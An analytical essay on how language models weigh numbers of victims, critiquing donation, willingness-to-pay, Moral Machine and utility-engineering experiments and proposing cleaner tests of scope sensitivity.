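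An experiment could test whether distress affects the gift by keeping the victim's description the same and starting the model's reply with either a high or a low distress rating, as though the model had written it. The model would then choose a gift. A larger gift after the high rating would show that the stated rating can affect the amount, though the model might only be keeping the gift consistent with the rating. Directly altering the model's internal representations of emotion would be a stronger test.

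## How gifts and ratings change as the number of victims rises

The famine letter and Rokia's story differ in both the number of victims and the detail about them. Raiyan's seventh experiment varies the number directly. The models read about hungry children in Mali, numbering 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000, and decide how much of $5 to give to Save the Children. Across 2,492 usable replies, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million.

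### From one child to three million

Each number of children comes in two versions. The plain version is one sentence about that many children in Mali who face severe hunger and may starve without help. The other adds a comparison, for example, that 100,000 children are "enough to fill a large football stadium". The comparisons raised gifts somewhat at the two largest numbers, but gifts still declined as the number of children rose.

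Each version seems to have had only about one wording. If 16 models had each answered 12 texts 13 times, they would have produced 2,496 replies, almost exactly as many as Raiyan collected. Each average is therefore probably based on about two sentences, compared with five stories in the basic experiment.

The two published averages give a scope exponent of

b = log(2.38 / 3.29) / log(3,000,000) ≈ −0.02

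In the seabird survey, b was about +0.02, and for gifts to children it was −0.02, both very close to 0. At −0.02, the gift falls by about 5 percent with each tenfold increase in the number of children, and by 28 percent over the whole range.

Raiyan fitted two curves to the gifts. A logarithmic curve in the number of children explains 6 percent of the variance, and a straight line explains 2 percent. Because the gifts fell as the number of children rose, the logarithmic curve is convex, which means it drops steeply at first and then levels off. Raiyan takes the result as confirmation of the predicted "concave" response, in which concern grows with the number of victims but each additional victim adds less, but a fall in gifts is not evidence for that shape. The straight line was also a weak comparison, because the first five numbers of children all lie within the first 4 percent of the range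 from one to three million, so its fit depends mostly on how the gifts for three million differ from the rest.

The published fits also suggest that gifts fell by less than 91 cents. If the replies were divided equally among the numbers of victims, a logarithmic curve that explains 6 percent of the variance would fall by about 11 cents for each tenfold increase in victims, or 70 cents over the whole range. The straight line also suggests a smaller fall, because it would have explained nearly 5 percent of the variance if a sixth of the replies had averaged $2.38. Perhaps $2.38 is the average for the plain version only.

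The models differed in how closely their gifts followed the number of children. The logarithmic curve explained 33 percent of the variance for Llama 3 70B and none for Granite or Qwen3 235B. These percentages measure how regularly gifts change with the number, not how much. A model whose gifts always fell from $3 to $2 could have a higher percentage than one whose gifts fell erratically from $5 to $1. Raiyan suggests that training explains the differences, but these models come from three developers and differ in many other ways.

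Raiyan also considers the curve stable because the overall average was almost the same at both temperatures, $2.84 and $2.87. This shows that the models were about equally generous overall, but as the number of victims rose, gifts could still have fallen steeply at one temperature and stayed level at the other.

### The name that disappears after the first child

The sample sentence about a single child gives her name, Amara, and her age, six. The sample for 100,000 children gives no names or ages, and a sentence about three million could not practically list them. The fall from $3.29 may therefore be partly due to the missing name and age.

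The overall average gift was $2.86, so gifts for the four victim counts between Amara and three million must have averaged about $2.85. About half of the fall therefore occurs between Amara and those four counts, and the missing name can explain only that half. The other half occurs between those counts and three million.

Even that half probably has more than one cause. In Raiyan's experiment comparing one child with eight, without giving names or ages, the average gift was 20 cents lower for the group. If the number of children has the same effect here, it accounts for nearly half of the 44-cent difference between Amara and the middle numbers, leaving about 24 cents for her name and age. Her age is more likely to explain the remainder, because adding an age raised gifts by 38 cents in the experiment that added details one at a time, while adding a name did not raise them. These comparisons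 are rough because those experiments asked for money for medical treatment.

Removing Amara's name and age would settle the question. So would naming her in every version, as in "Amara, aged 6, and 99 other children", which would also show whether a named child still attracts money when she is one of many.

The remaining fall of about 47 cents is larger than the gap in the most comparable experiments, where the named child received 16 to 36 cents more than the famine victims. The famine letter's large numbers could therefore explain much or all of the apparent preference for Rokia.

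### Children in need and children helped

According to Raiyan's design section, a "normatively rational agent" should give in proportion to the number of victims, or at least give more as the number rises. This standard is mostly wrong for this prompt, because $5 can feed only a few children however many are hungry.

Suppose it costs $2 to feed a child for a week, and a donor wants to feed as many children as possible with $5. The donor gives $2 if one child is hungry and $4 if two are. If three or more are hungry, the donor gives the whole $5, whether there are ten or three million. A less generous donor who would give $3 to feed some of ten hungry children has no reason to give more when there are a thousand.

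Raiyan's claim is more plausible for a donor who wants to give a fair share. If a million people read the same appeal and each wants to pay an equal part of the total cost, each should pay far more for three million children than for ten. A larger crisis might also let a charity buy food more cheaply, but it might attract more government money and leave less for an individual donor to do. The prompt gives no information about other donors or costs, so equal gifts are the natural default.

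By that standard, Qwen3's flat response may be the consistent one, although Raiyan calls it "total scale neglect". Granite's flat response is less informative because Granite gave nearly everyone the full $5 in the basic experiment. The same standard does not justify giving less as the number of victims rises, as some models did.

The prompt is also unclear about whether the money would reach these children. The gift's stated purpose is to relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but Mali is in West Africa. This mismatch is the same however many children the prompt mentions, so it cannot explain the decline. Still, a model that detected it would have little basis for predicting what its gift would do.

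To find out whether a model values helping more people, the prompt has to change how many people the money helps. These two prompts keep the quantities apart:

- "In one region, [10 / 1,000 / 100,000] children are hungry. Every $5 feeds one child for a week. You have $5. How much do you give?"
- "In one region, 100,000 children are hungry. A project will feed [10 / 1,000 / 100,000] of them for a week. What is the most that a foundation with $100 million should pay for it?"

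A donor who cares equally about every child should have an exponent of 0 on the first prompt and close to 1 on the second. If the foundation would pay $50 to feed ten children, it should pay up to $5,000 to feed a thousand and $500,000 to feed 100,000. A model with exponents near 0 on both prompts ignores the number even when it matters. A weakness of the second prompt is that a model could multiply the usual price of a week's food by the number of children without considering what feeding them is worth. Replacing food with something that has no familiar price would make that shortcut harder.

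### What a five-dollar scale can record

The five-dollar limit would have hidden a proportionate response even if Raiyan had varied the number of children helped. If gifts had risen from $1 for one child to $5 for three million, the largest possible increase, the exponent would have been only 0.11. The actual average gift was $3.29, which left much more room to detect a fall than a rise. Starting from that average, the exponent could not have exceeded 0.03 even if every model had given $5 for three million children.

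Ratings are no better, because they can show whether more victims cause more concern but not how much more. The ratings in this experiment run from 1 to 5, and in some later ones from 1 to 7. A rise from 1 to 7 over the same range gives an exponent of 0.13, but it isn't clear that a rating of 6 means twice as much concern as a rating of 3. On the magnitude scale for earthquakes, one extra point means ten times as much ground movement. A model that used the rating scale this way could rate one child's hunger 1 and a million children's hunger 7 while valuing every child equally. Raiyan planned to analyse ratings as well as gifts, but the results for this experiment include only the gifts.

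A wider scale does not necessarily solve the problem. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* asked nine instruction-tuned models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 to +50. That scale is wide enough for proportionate answers, such as 50 for winning £12 and 1 for winning £0.20. Yet when the models rated one amount at a time, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. Gemini 3 Flash used about three quarters of the positive scale for wins of £2 or less. A prompt with only one amount doesn't show whether larger ones will follow, so a model may use most of the scale on a small one. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, the ratings became nearly proportional.

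The same thing could happen with victims. A single child starving is extremely upsetting, so a model could reasonably rate it 5 out of 5, leaving no higher rating for a famine.

### Prices, votes and equivalent lives

Open-ended amounts have no ceiling, but they have other problems. In one of the earliest scope tests of a language model, an informal experiment, the ChatGPT model GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say what percentage of revenue a company should spend to solve a problem that made each affected employee lose one working day a week. The share of the workforce affected varied, and once it passed 25 percent, the model's answer stopped changing.

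That experiment concerned employees rather than victims, but it avoided the confusion between need and help because the money would solve the problem for everyone affected. If each affected employee misses one of five working days, the company loses 5 percent of its labour when a quarter of the staff are affected and 20 percent when all of them are, so recommending the same spending in both cases is hard to justify. The model also gave almost the same answers when the affected employees could not work at all. It remained insensitive when asked to explain its reasoning, but not when it answered all the versions in one conversation. The test was quick and rough, and it used a model long out of date.

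*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports a much more careful test on newer models, adapted from a survey on water quality in three American river basins. Each of six models advised a family of four on whether to vote for a policy that would improve the water and charge the family a fixed yearly tax for five years. The researchers asked about ten tax amounts between $20 and $3,000, ten times each. They treated the lowest tax that got fewer than half yes votes as the most the family should pay.

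The advisory role makes mistakes easier to identify. A person who would pay less for a larger improvement may have unusual preferences or may not have thought it through, but an adviser who tells a family to pay less for a policy than for a smaller one it fully includes has made an error.

One scope test varied the quality of water on a scale from level 1 (natural) to level 6 (extremely degraded). Raising all the worse water to level 2 does everything that raising it to level 3 does, and more, so it should be worth at least as much. The models valued the larger improvement less in only one case, and that difference was within the range of chance.

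Another test varied the size of the area to be cleaned up. The full region included the family's own watershed and was about 25 times as large, so cleaning up the region should have been worth at least as much. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest failure, Sonnet 4.5 valued the region at $919 and the watershed at $1,620 for a family with an income of $35,000.

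Passing this test does not require much sensitivity to scope. The table shows values for a family with an income of $75,000, which Alexander and Kling estimated by fitting a curve to all the votes. It also shows the exponents these values imply for a 25-fold increase in area. The human values come from the original survey and are only roughly comparable, partly because people's own watersheds varied in size.

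| Adviser or respondents | Improvement | Own watershed | Full region | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | All water up one level | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | All water to at least level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | All water up one level | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | All water to at least level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| People | All water up one level | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
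| People | All water to at least level 3 | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

Sonnet 5's apparent failure in the second row could be due to chance, and it does not appear in the first measure, which is based on the lowest rejected tax. Both new models seem slightly more sensitive to area than people are, but every exponent is far closer to 0 than to 1.

An exponent of 1 would be the wrong target here because a family benefits most from clean water near home. Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement in a distant watershed at $462, less than half its value for the local one. Even at $462 for each of the other 24 watershed-sized areas, improving the whole region would be worth more than $12,000 a year, about a sixth of the family's income. A family might care about all that water and still be unable to afford it, so a foundation with a large budget is a better test of concern for numbers than a household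 or someone with $5.

The same models responded strongly to the family's income. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the exponent relating value to income ranged from 1.0 to 2.2, so the models' small response to area isn't due to a general tendency to stay near a usual figure.

The models' answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Alexander and Kling asked four older models for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Claude Haiku 4.5's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. But when it voted on taxes for the local and distant watersheds at an income of $75,000, it said yes every time, even at $3,000. GPT-4o mini showed a similar contradiction. Such votes give no usable estimate of scope sensitivity, because a model that accepts every tax does so for large and small improvements alike. The researchers did not test whether putting "No" before "Yes" in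 the prompt contributed to this.

Asking a model how many lives are worth a given cost, instead of what cost a given number of lives is worth, can reverse the apparent result. Governments often use a fixed amount, the *value of a statistical life*, for each death that a regulation is expected to prevent, which corresponds to an exponent b of 1. For example, a model's answers might rise only fivefold whenever the number in the question rises tenfold. If it answers that saving 10 lives is worth $100 million, it will answer $500 million for 100 lives, so the value per life falls from $10 million to $5 million and b is about 0.7. If the question gives the cost instead, and the model answers 10 lives for $100 million, it will answer 50 lives for $1 billion, so the value per life rises from $10 million to $20 million and b is about 1.4.

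An experiment with 600 Americans found this reversal in people. Participants told that a regulation would prolong 10, 100 or 1,000 lives gave answers that implied a lower value per life as the number rose. Those told that it would cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion implied a higher value per life as the cost rose. An exponent from either question alone could therefore reflect a habit of adjusting answers too little rather than a view about lives. A test on a model should include both questions to check whether the answers agree.

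### When a benchmark counts scope sensitivity

Some benchmarks include scope sensitivity among several criteria for judging a model's written answers. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, which tests how models reason about animal welfare, requires them to prioritize severe harm over minor harm and harm to many animals over harm to fewer. Like the comparison between a watershed and a region, this tests only whether a model ranks the harms in the right order. A model meets this requirement whether it treats the suffering of 10,000 hens as slightly worse than the suffering of one hen or as 10,000 times worse.

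*Which AI Cares Most About Animals?* is a site that ranks models on 13 criteria, including scope sensitivity, by asking 114 questions ten times each. Another language model scores each answer 1 or 0, which leaves out detail. For example, an answer that mentions the number of animals might get a 1 even if the number has no effect on what the model recommends. According to a caution on the site, the scores measure how models talk about animal welfare. A benchmark could measure scope sensitivity by asking the same question with different numbers of animals and comparing the recommendations.

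### Large numbers inside the model

A model might respond weakly to large numbers because of how it represents them. When it processes a number, it computes a long list of internal values. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the number from this list, or compare the lists for different numbers to see which numbers the model represents similarly.

Several studies have found that language models compress larger numbers. According to *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), models keep numbers in order but place larger ones closer together, much as young children do when they mark numbers on a line. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) reports similar spacing in ALBERT, a small older model, and suggests that the spacing may reflect how often different numbers appear in text. On a fully logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is as large as the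 step from one million to ten million.

The probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) recover the logarithm of each number rather than the number itself, although the title suggests otherwise. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes other apparent disagreements to the size of the range. The spacing between representations is logarithmic over a wide range but nearly even over a narrow one, just as a small part of a curve looks straight. The logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in how far apart the representations were, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the number of digits.

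Compression of this kind is a poor explanation for Raiyan's result, because the models' gifts fell as the number of children rose. If a model's gift followed its internal scale, it would show weak sensitivity to number but would still rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase, for example from $1 for one child to $2 for ten and $3 for a hundred.

Compression also does not prevent exact calculation, because a model can represent a number's size on a compressed scale and still hold more exact information about the same number. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that different models represent numbers with similar repeating wave patterns that remain accurate as the model processes them. The more precise these patterns were, the better the models did at arithmetic.

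A model may also fail to use information it holds internally when it answers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes of fairly small models could tell which of two numbers was larger. When asked directly about numbers written in different notations, the models were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time, while guessing would score 50 percent. Raiyan's prompts use ordinary numerals, which are easier, and most of the models Raiyan tested are much larger. But the result shows why finding the number of victims inside a model with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it when choosing a gift.

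To check whether poor arithmetic explains why a model's recommendations don't scale with the number of victims, researchers can ask it how many times larger one famine is than another, and how many people a given budget would feed in each. If it answers correctly but still recommends the same budget for feeding ten children as for feeding a thousand, poor arithmetic is not the reason. For open models, researchers could also replace the internal representation of "100 children" with that of "100,000 children" while keeping the text the same. If the recommended budget changes as much as it does when the text changes, the model is using that representation to choose the amount.

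## How models choose between groups of different sizes

Gifts and ratings can't go above the top of their scale, but a choice between rescuing 100 people and rescuing 1,000 has no such limit. However, the choice shows only which group the model prefers. A model that always rescues the larger group orders the numbers correctly, but it would make the same choices whether it valued 1,000 lives ten times as much as 100 (a scope exponent of 1) or only 2 percent more (an exponent of 0.01).

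### A choice that tests proportion

To measure proportion, an experimenter has to put the larger group at a disadvantage. Suppose a rescue service can either save 100 people for certain or attempt a rescue that has a 10 percent chance of saving N people and otherwise saves nobody. A model that weighs each outcome by its probability switches to the attempt when 0.1 × N^b exceeds 100^b. The switch comes at

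N = 100 × 10^(1/b)

| Scope exponent b | Smallest group worth the attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 1 trillion |

A model with an exponent of 0.1 would not choose the attempt even if it could save everyone who has ever lived. It would still choose to save 1,000 people over 100 if both rescues were certain.

A model might also choose the certain rescue because it is averse to risk. Researchers can test this by making both rescues risky, for example by offering a 50 percent chance of saving 100 people or a 5 percent chance of saving N. A model that only weighs outcomes by probability will switch at the same N as before. If the model switches at a much smaller N, certainty explained part of its earlier preference. The model could still be averse to low-probability options in general, so the exponent is more convincing if it agrees with one estimated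 from a question without risk, such as how much a foundation should pay to feed more children.

Trading lives against some other harm doesn't show whether a model discounts large numbers. Suppose a model treats 100 lives as equal to 10,000 broken legs, and 1,000 lives as equal to 100,000 broken legs. It may value both harms in proportion to their number, or it may discount large numbers of both to the same degree.

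### Sparing more people in the Moral Machine

Much of the evidence on models' rescue choices comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018 in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' ages, whether they were people or pets, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were on each side.

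*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) put such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and estimated the effect of each additional character. A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), extended the comparison to 52 models. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios by picking "Case 1" or "Case 2".

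These studies measure a preference by its *average marginal component effect*. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains this as the difference between the probabilities of sparing two kinds of character. For group size, this is the probability of sparing the larger group minus the probability of sparing the smaller one. Since only one group survives, an effect of 0.6 means the larger group survives about 80 percent of the time and the smaller group about 20 percent. The last column of the table shows the effects converted in this way.

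| Model or respondents | Effect of number | Larger group spared |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | nearly always |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | over 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | over 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| People | 0.6 to 0.7 | 80% to 85% |
| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| Most Llama models | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60% to 95% |
| PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | 35% |

The human figure is a range because bin Ahmad and Takemoto give it as 0.6 in one passage and 0.7 in another. All of these models are now old, but their results varied widely, and several spared the larger group more consistently than people did.

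It isn't obvious that a model should match the human figure. An 80 percent average among people could come from four in five always sparing the larger group and the rest never doing so. In that case, a model that spares the larger group in 80 percent of its answers would match the average but behave like no individual person, while a model that always spares the larger group would behave like most people.

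PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B spared the smaller group about two thirds of the time. If the larger group is equally likely to appear first or second, a habit of picking the first option can't explain this, because it would produce almost no preference for either group. The models may have confused the people who would die with the people who would be saved. That mistake should also make them spare pets over people, so it would be useful to check whether they do.

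GPT-4o's effect of number is close to the human one, but other effects are not. Its effect for law-abiding characters was 0.8, compared with 0.4 in people, so it responded slightly more to legality than to number, while people responded more to number. These averages don't establish whether GPT-4o would spare two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, which could be tested by giving it that choice directly.

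A single score for closeness to people can hide such differences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives most models 10,000 scenarios, estimates all nine effects, and combines each model's differences from people into one distance. A model whose effect of number is off by 0.3 but which matches people on everything else has a distance of 0.3, the same as a model that is off by 0.1 on all nine effects. Larger models could therefore be closer to people overall but further from them in their response to number.

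Moral Machine groups have at most five characters, so even the effect of each additional character doesn't show how models value thousands of lives. The effects also measure how often a model spares the larger group, which can't be converted into a scope exponent. A model with an exponent near 0 may still always spare the larger group when nothing else differs, and one with an exponent of 1 may spare the smaller group because its members are younger.

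Trolley problems are harder to interpret because they also involve killing. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A model that refuses to divert it may take the four extra deaths into account but give more weight to avoiding killing. An experimenter can test this by raising the number on the main track from five to 500 and then to 500,000. A model that refuses at five and agrees at 500 is taking number into account. One that always refuses may be following a rule against killing or ignoring the number. A version in which neither choice involves killing would help distinguish these explanations.

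The experiment should also vary the wording, which strongly affected models' verdicts on the disputes van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied. Averaging a model's choices over several wordings would be better than calling it utilitarian based on one.

### From choices to a utility curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) combine many of a model's choices into an estimate of how much it values each outcome, called the outcome's *utility*. They present two options as observations about the state of the world, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and ask which implied state the model would prefer. The model must answer only "A" or "B".

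In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, which gives a percentage rather than a single choice. Their main set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, so they compare only 8,965, concentrating on pairs whose ranking is still uncertain.

They then fit a *random-utility model*, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little from one answer to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx², and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

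P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a particular value. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time. The fitting procedure runs this reasoning backwards, adjusting the averages and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones.

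The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 percent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting. When Mazeika and colleagues applied the same procedure to random answers, it predicted about half. GPT-4o's choices were therefore far from random, at least with this prompt.

To study numbers, the researchers use outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country. They fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities for each X:

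U(N) = k × ln(N) + c

Here k describes how steeply utility rises with number, and c is the utility of a single unit. (The paper uses other letters, one of which already stands for the scope exponent here.)

Mazeika and colleagues write that this curve often fits very well. The fit they display is for GPT-4o's choices about amounts of wellbeing for particular individuals, not numbers of lives. They also excluded anyone or anything whose curve had an average squared error above 0.05. Their exchange rates therefore come only from cases where the logarithmic form held, and aren't evidence that it holds for every group or model.

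Where the logarithmic curve holds, every tenfold increase in lives saved adds the same amount of utility. Going from one life to ten adds k × ln(10), or about 2.3k, and so does going from 100,000 to 1,000,000, although the first step saves nine more people and the second saves 900,000 more. If the curve measured how much the model values lives, each extra life in the second step would count, on average, for a hundred-thousandth as much as each extra life in the first.

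The utility curve doesn't have a scope exponent because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every utility changes no predicted choice, but it does change the ratio between the utilities of 1,000 lives and 10 lives.

### Diminishing concern or inconsistent choices

The difference in utility between two options depends on how consistently the model chooses one over the other. If a model picks 20 lives over 10 in 93 percent of its answers, and 200,000 over 100,000 equally often, the difference in utility is the same for both pairs. This doesn't mean the model values 10 extra lives as much as 100,000 extra lives, because the two comparisons may just be equally easy for it.

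The table shows how often two hypothetical models would choose the larger group. The first values a group in exact proportion to its size, but its estimate of each group's value varies randomly by about 30 percent. The second values a group by the logarithm of its size, and its estimates vary randomly by the same amount at every size. That amount is set so that both models choose the larger group equally often when it is twice the size of the smaller one.

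| Size of larger group relative to smaller | Proportional value, 30 percent variation | Logarithmic value, constant variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 82% | 81% |
| 2 times | 93% | 93% |
| 3 times | 98% | 99% |
| 10 times | 99.9% | 100% |

It would be hard to tell these models apart with only 20 answers per pair. The random-utility model could describe either one because it estimates a separate variance for each outcome. The reported curves fit the logarithmic description, but choices like these give little reason to prefer it.

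If a model always chooses the larger group, its choices determine the order of the utilities but not the distances between them. Comparisons with other outcomes may supply some information about those distances, but otherwise they depend on the fitting procedure. A procedure that spaced groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people evenly would produce a logarithmic curve, regardless of how the model valued additional lives.

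How researchers treat the order of the options also matters. Language models sometimes answer "A" even after the two options are swapped. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it changed its answer when the amount was $10,000 or $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret repeated A's as indifference and count them as a 50–50 preference. Their evidence is that this improves predictions of other choices across many models.

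That is a sensible way to handle a position bias, but it can hide a weak preference. A model that slightly favours saving 12 people over 10, but has a stronger tendency to answer "A", will also come out at 50–50. Its apparent indifference would reflect the answer format as well as the value it places on two more lives.

The random-utility fit can put amounts of money in the wrong order. A critic who reran the experiment found cases in which it ranked $600,000 above $800,000. The paper's first author replied that nearby amounts normally swap places sometimes in noisy data, and that the order was often correct when the researchers compared every pair. The critic also expected a model to order such pairs correctly when asked about them directly. These errors suggest that part of the uncertainty comes from the estimates rather than the model.

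A gamble can separate diminishing concern from inconsistency. Offer the model a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a coin flip that saves one person on heads and a million on tails. On the logarithmic curve, the coin flip has an average utility of

½ × k ln(1) + ½ × k ln(1,000,000) + c = k ln(1,000) + c

which is exactly the utility of saving 1,000 people. A model that followed the curve would be indifferent between the two. A model that valued lives in proportion would choose the coin flip, which saves about 500,000 people on average, unless it strongly disliked the risk.

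Mazeika and colleagues test whether the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, and they find smaller errors in more capable models. But their example is a 50 percent chance of $100, and they report each model's average error without a separate result for lives. The existing evidence is therefore consistent with diminishing concern but does not establish it.

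### Trading one group's lives for another's

With a curve for each group, the researchers can calculate an *exchange rate*, the number of lives from one group that a model's choices treat as equal to one life from another. If the curves for Japanese and American lives have the same slope k, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

exp((cJapan − cUS) / k)

Mazeika and colleagues put this figure at roughly ten for GPT-4o. They also report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life and that it values American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. According to the paper, the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

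The formula shows that an exchange rate depends on both the model's preference between groups and its response to number. A weak response to number makes k small, which turns a slight preference between groups into a very large exchange rate. If a model values one Japanese person v times as much as one American, and the scope exponent b is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is v^(1/b). A rate of ten then means that the model values the Japanese person ten times as much if b = 1, but only 1.26 times as much if b = 0.1.

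Both models would choose to save one Japanese person over nine Americans, which should worry anyone relying on them to allocate rescues. Without national bias, the first model's choices would be fair, but the second would still give far too little weight to the number of people.

A single exchange rate can also be misleading when the slopes differ. Suppose k is 0.5 for Japanese lives and 0.4 for American lives, and one life from either country has the same utility. Ten Japanese lives then equal about 18 American lives, and 1,000 Japanese lives equal about 5,600. The rate rises from 1 American life per Japanese life for a single life to 5.6 for a group of 1,000, though the model is the same. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one rate, which is convenient but hides this dependence on group size.

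### Stating who dies in each option

In these experiments, a model might choose between option A, in which 600 Christians "are saved from terminal illness", and option B, in which 500 Muslims are saved. The prompt doesn't specify what happens to the Muslims under option A. The critic suspected that models were comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save, and rewrote the options to include who dies. In the new version, 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die under option A, and 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die under option B.

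The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates in the critic's runs, some of them rounded.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences shrank, and the critic doubted that all the remaining differences were distinguishable from zero. This is strong evidence that the original rates don't measure a fixed value that GPT-4o attaches to each life. The new rates may not measure one either, since another reasonable wording could change them again.

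The news interpretation can explain some odd preferences. The critic gives the example of hearing that a person has been cured of malaria. This is good news in Nigeria, where the disease is common, but in the United States it also suggests that malaria may be spreading. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerians more than Americans.

The new wording may also have led the model to give more weight to number, because each option now gives the size of both groups. A higher k would lower the exchange rates even if the model's preference between groups stayed the same. If only k had changed, by the same factor for every group, the logarithms of all the rates in an experiment would have shrunk by that factor. The logarithms for the two countries shrank by factors of about 3.6 and 3.3, which fits fairly well. The factors for Christians and Muslims were about 5.6 and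 1.8, so something else must have changed in that experiment. Comparing the slopes under the two wordings would give a clearer answer.

The paper's first author replied that the prompt is deliberately about states of the world relative to an assumed starting point. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether choosing one option ruled out the other. He argued that stating the deaths changes which states of the world the options describe, so the utilities need not be the same. He also reported that adding the phrase "who would otherwise die" to the original options hardly changed the utilities. He considered malaria a poor comparison because people die of terminal illness everywhere.

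He later argued that the terminal-illness options already made it clear that only one group would live. The critic pointed out that this conflicted with the earlier account of the prompt, and asked why spelling out the deaths had made such a difference. I don't think the reply answers that question, because if GPT-4o had already understood that the other group would die, saying so should have changed little.

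The first author has a good answer to another of the critic's examples. With the options in one order, GPT-4o mini appeared to prefer $30 to saving a dying person 68 percent of the time. The first author ran the same prompt and found that the model chose the person more than 95 percent of the time. The critic then repeated the test and got widely varying results. The researchers had included sums of money only to help estimate the other utilities, and nearly all the sums ranked below saving lives, so this example casts little doubt on the exchange rates between groups.

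Mazeika and colleagues tested several changes of wording, including different languages, typing errors and rephrased questions, and the utilities remained highly correlated. But a correlation across many outcomes can stay high while exchange rates change severalfold. The utilities range from about −3 to 3. If k is 0.3, raising one group's curve by 0.3 would barely affect the correlation but would multiply that group's exchange rate by 2.7.

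Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that their prompts don't give models a shared starting point, which supports part of the critique. For example, if a model's starting point is that cancer is already cured, it may assign little utility to news of a cure. They say this caused little distortion in practice but recommend further study.

A later rerun of the exchange-rate method on newer models produced quite different rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". Since these terms usually describe the same people, the models must have been responding partly to the tone of the label. Grok 4 apparently treated groups more equally than other models did. The rerun has the same wording problem as the original, so differences between models may partly reflect how each one interprets the prompt.

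### Numbers in medical and charitable advice

A model that advises a hospital or a charity has to consider the number of people affected along with other factors, as it does when choosing between two Moral Machine groups. FairFund-Bench, which has models divide aid money, compares claimants' stories and conduct, not the number of people a grant would help. A model could treat claimants of every race alike and still recommend a programme for ten people over an equally good one for a thousand.

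A test of medical advice could ask a model which of two groups of patients to treat when there are only enough staff for one group. Treatment would save nine of the ten patients in the first group (90 percent) or 15 of the 50 in the second (30 percent). A model that chooses the first group may be following the success rate instead of the number saved. If it still chooses that group when the second has 500 patients, it is giving very little weight to the number saved. The experimenter should also vary the order of the groups and include cases in which the smaller group is the right choice, so that a model can't pass by always treating the larger group.

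Another pair of options can test whether models, like people, prefer to save a larger share of those at risk. One disaster programme saves 900 of 1,000 people in danger, and another saves 1,000 of 100,000 at the same cost. A model should choose the second if it counts lives and the first if it goes by the share saved. Rescue questions that leave out the number at risk can't distinguish between these two kinds of model. Neither can the critic's version, because the group with more survivors is also the larger share of the people in danger.

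Charities often have to choose between certainty and scale. A donor might support a feeding programme that will almost certainly save 100 children, or research with a 10 percent chance of saving many more. An adviser who values each child equally would recommend the research if it could save more than 1,000 children, but one with a scope exponent of 0.5 would do so only if it could save more than 10,000. A test could find where a model switches by varying the number of children the research could save and asking for a recommendation each time.

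## Judging cases one at a time or side by side

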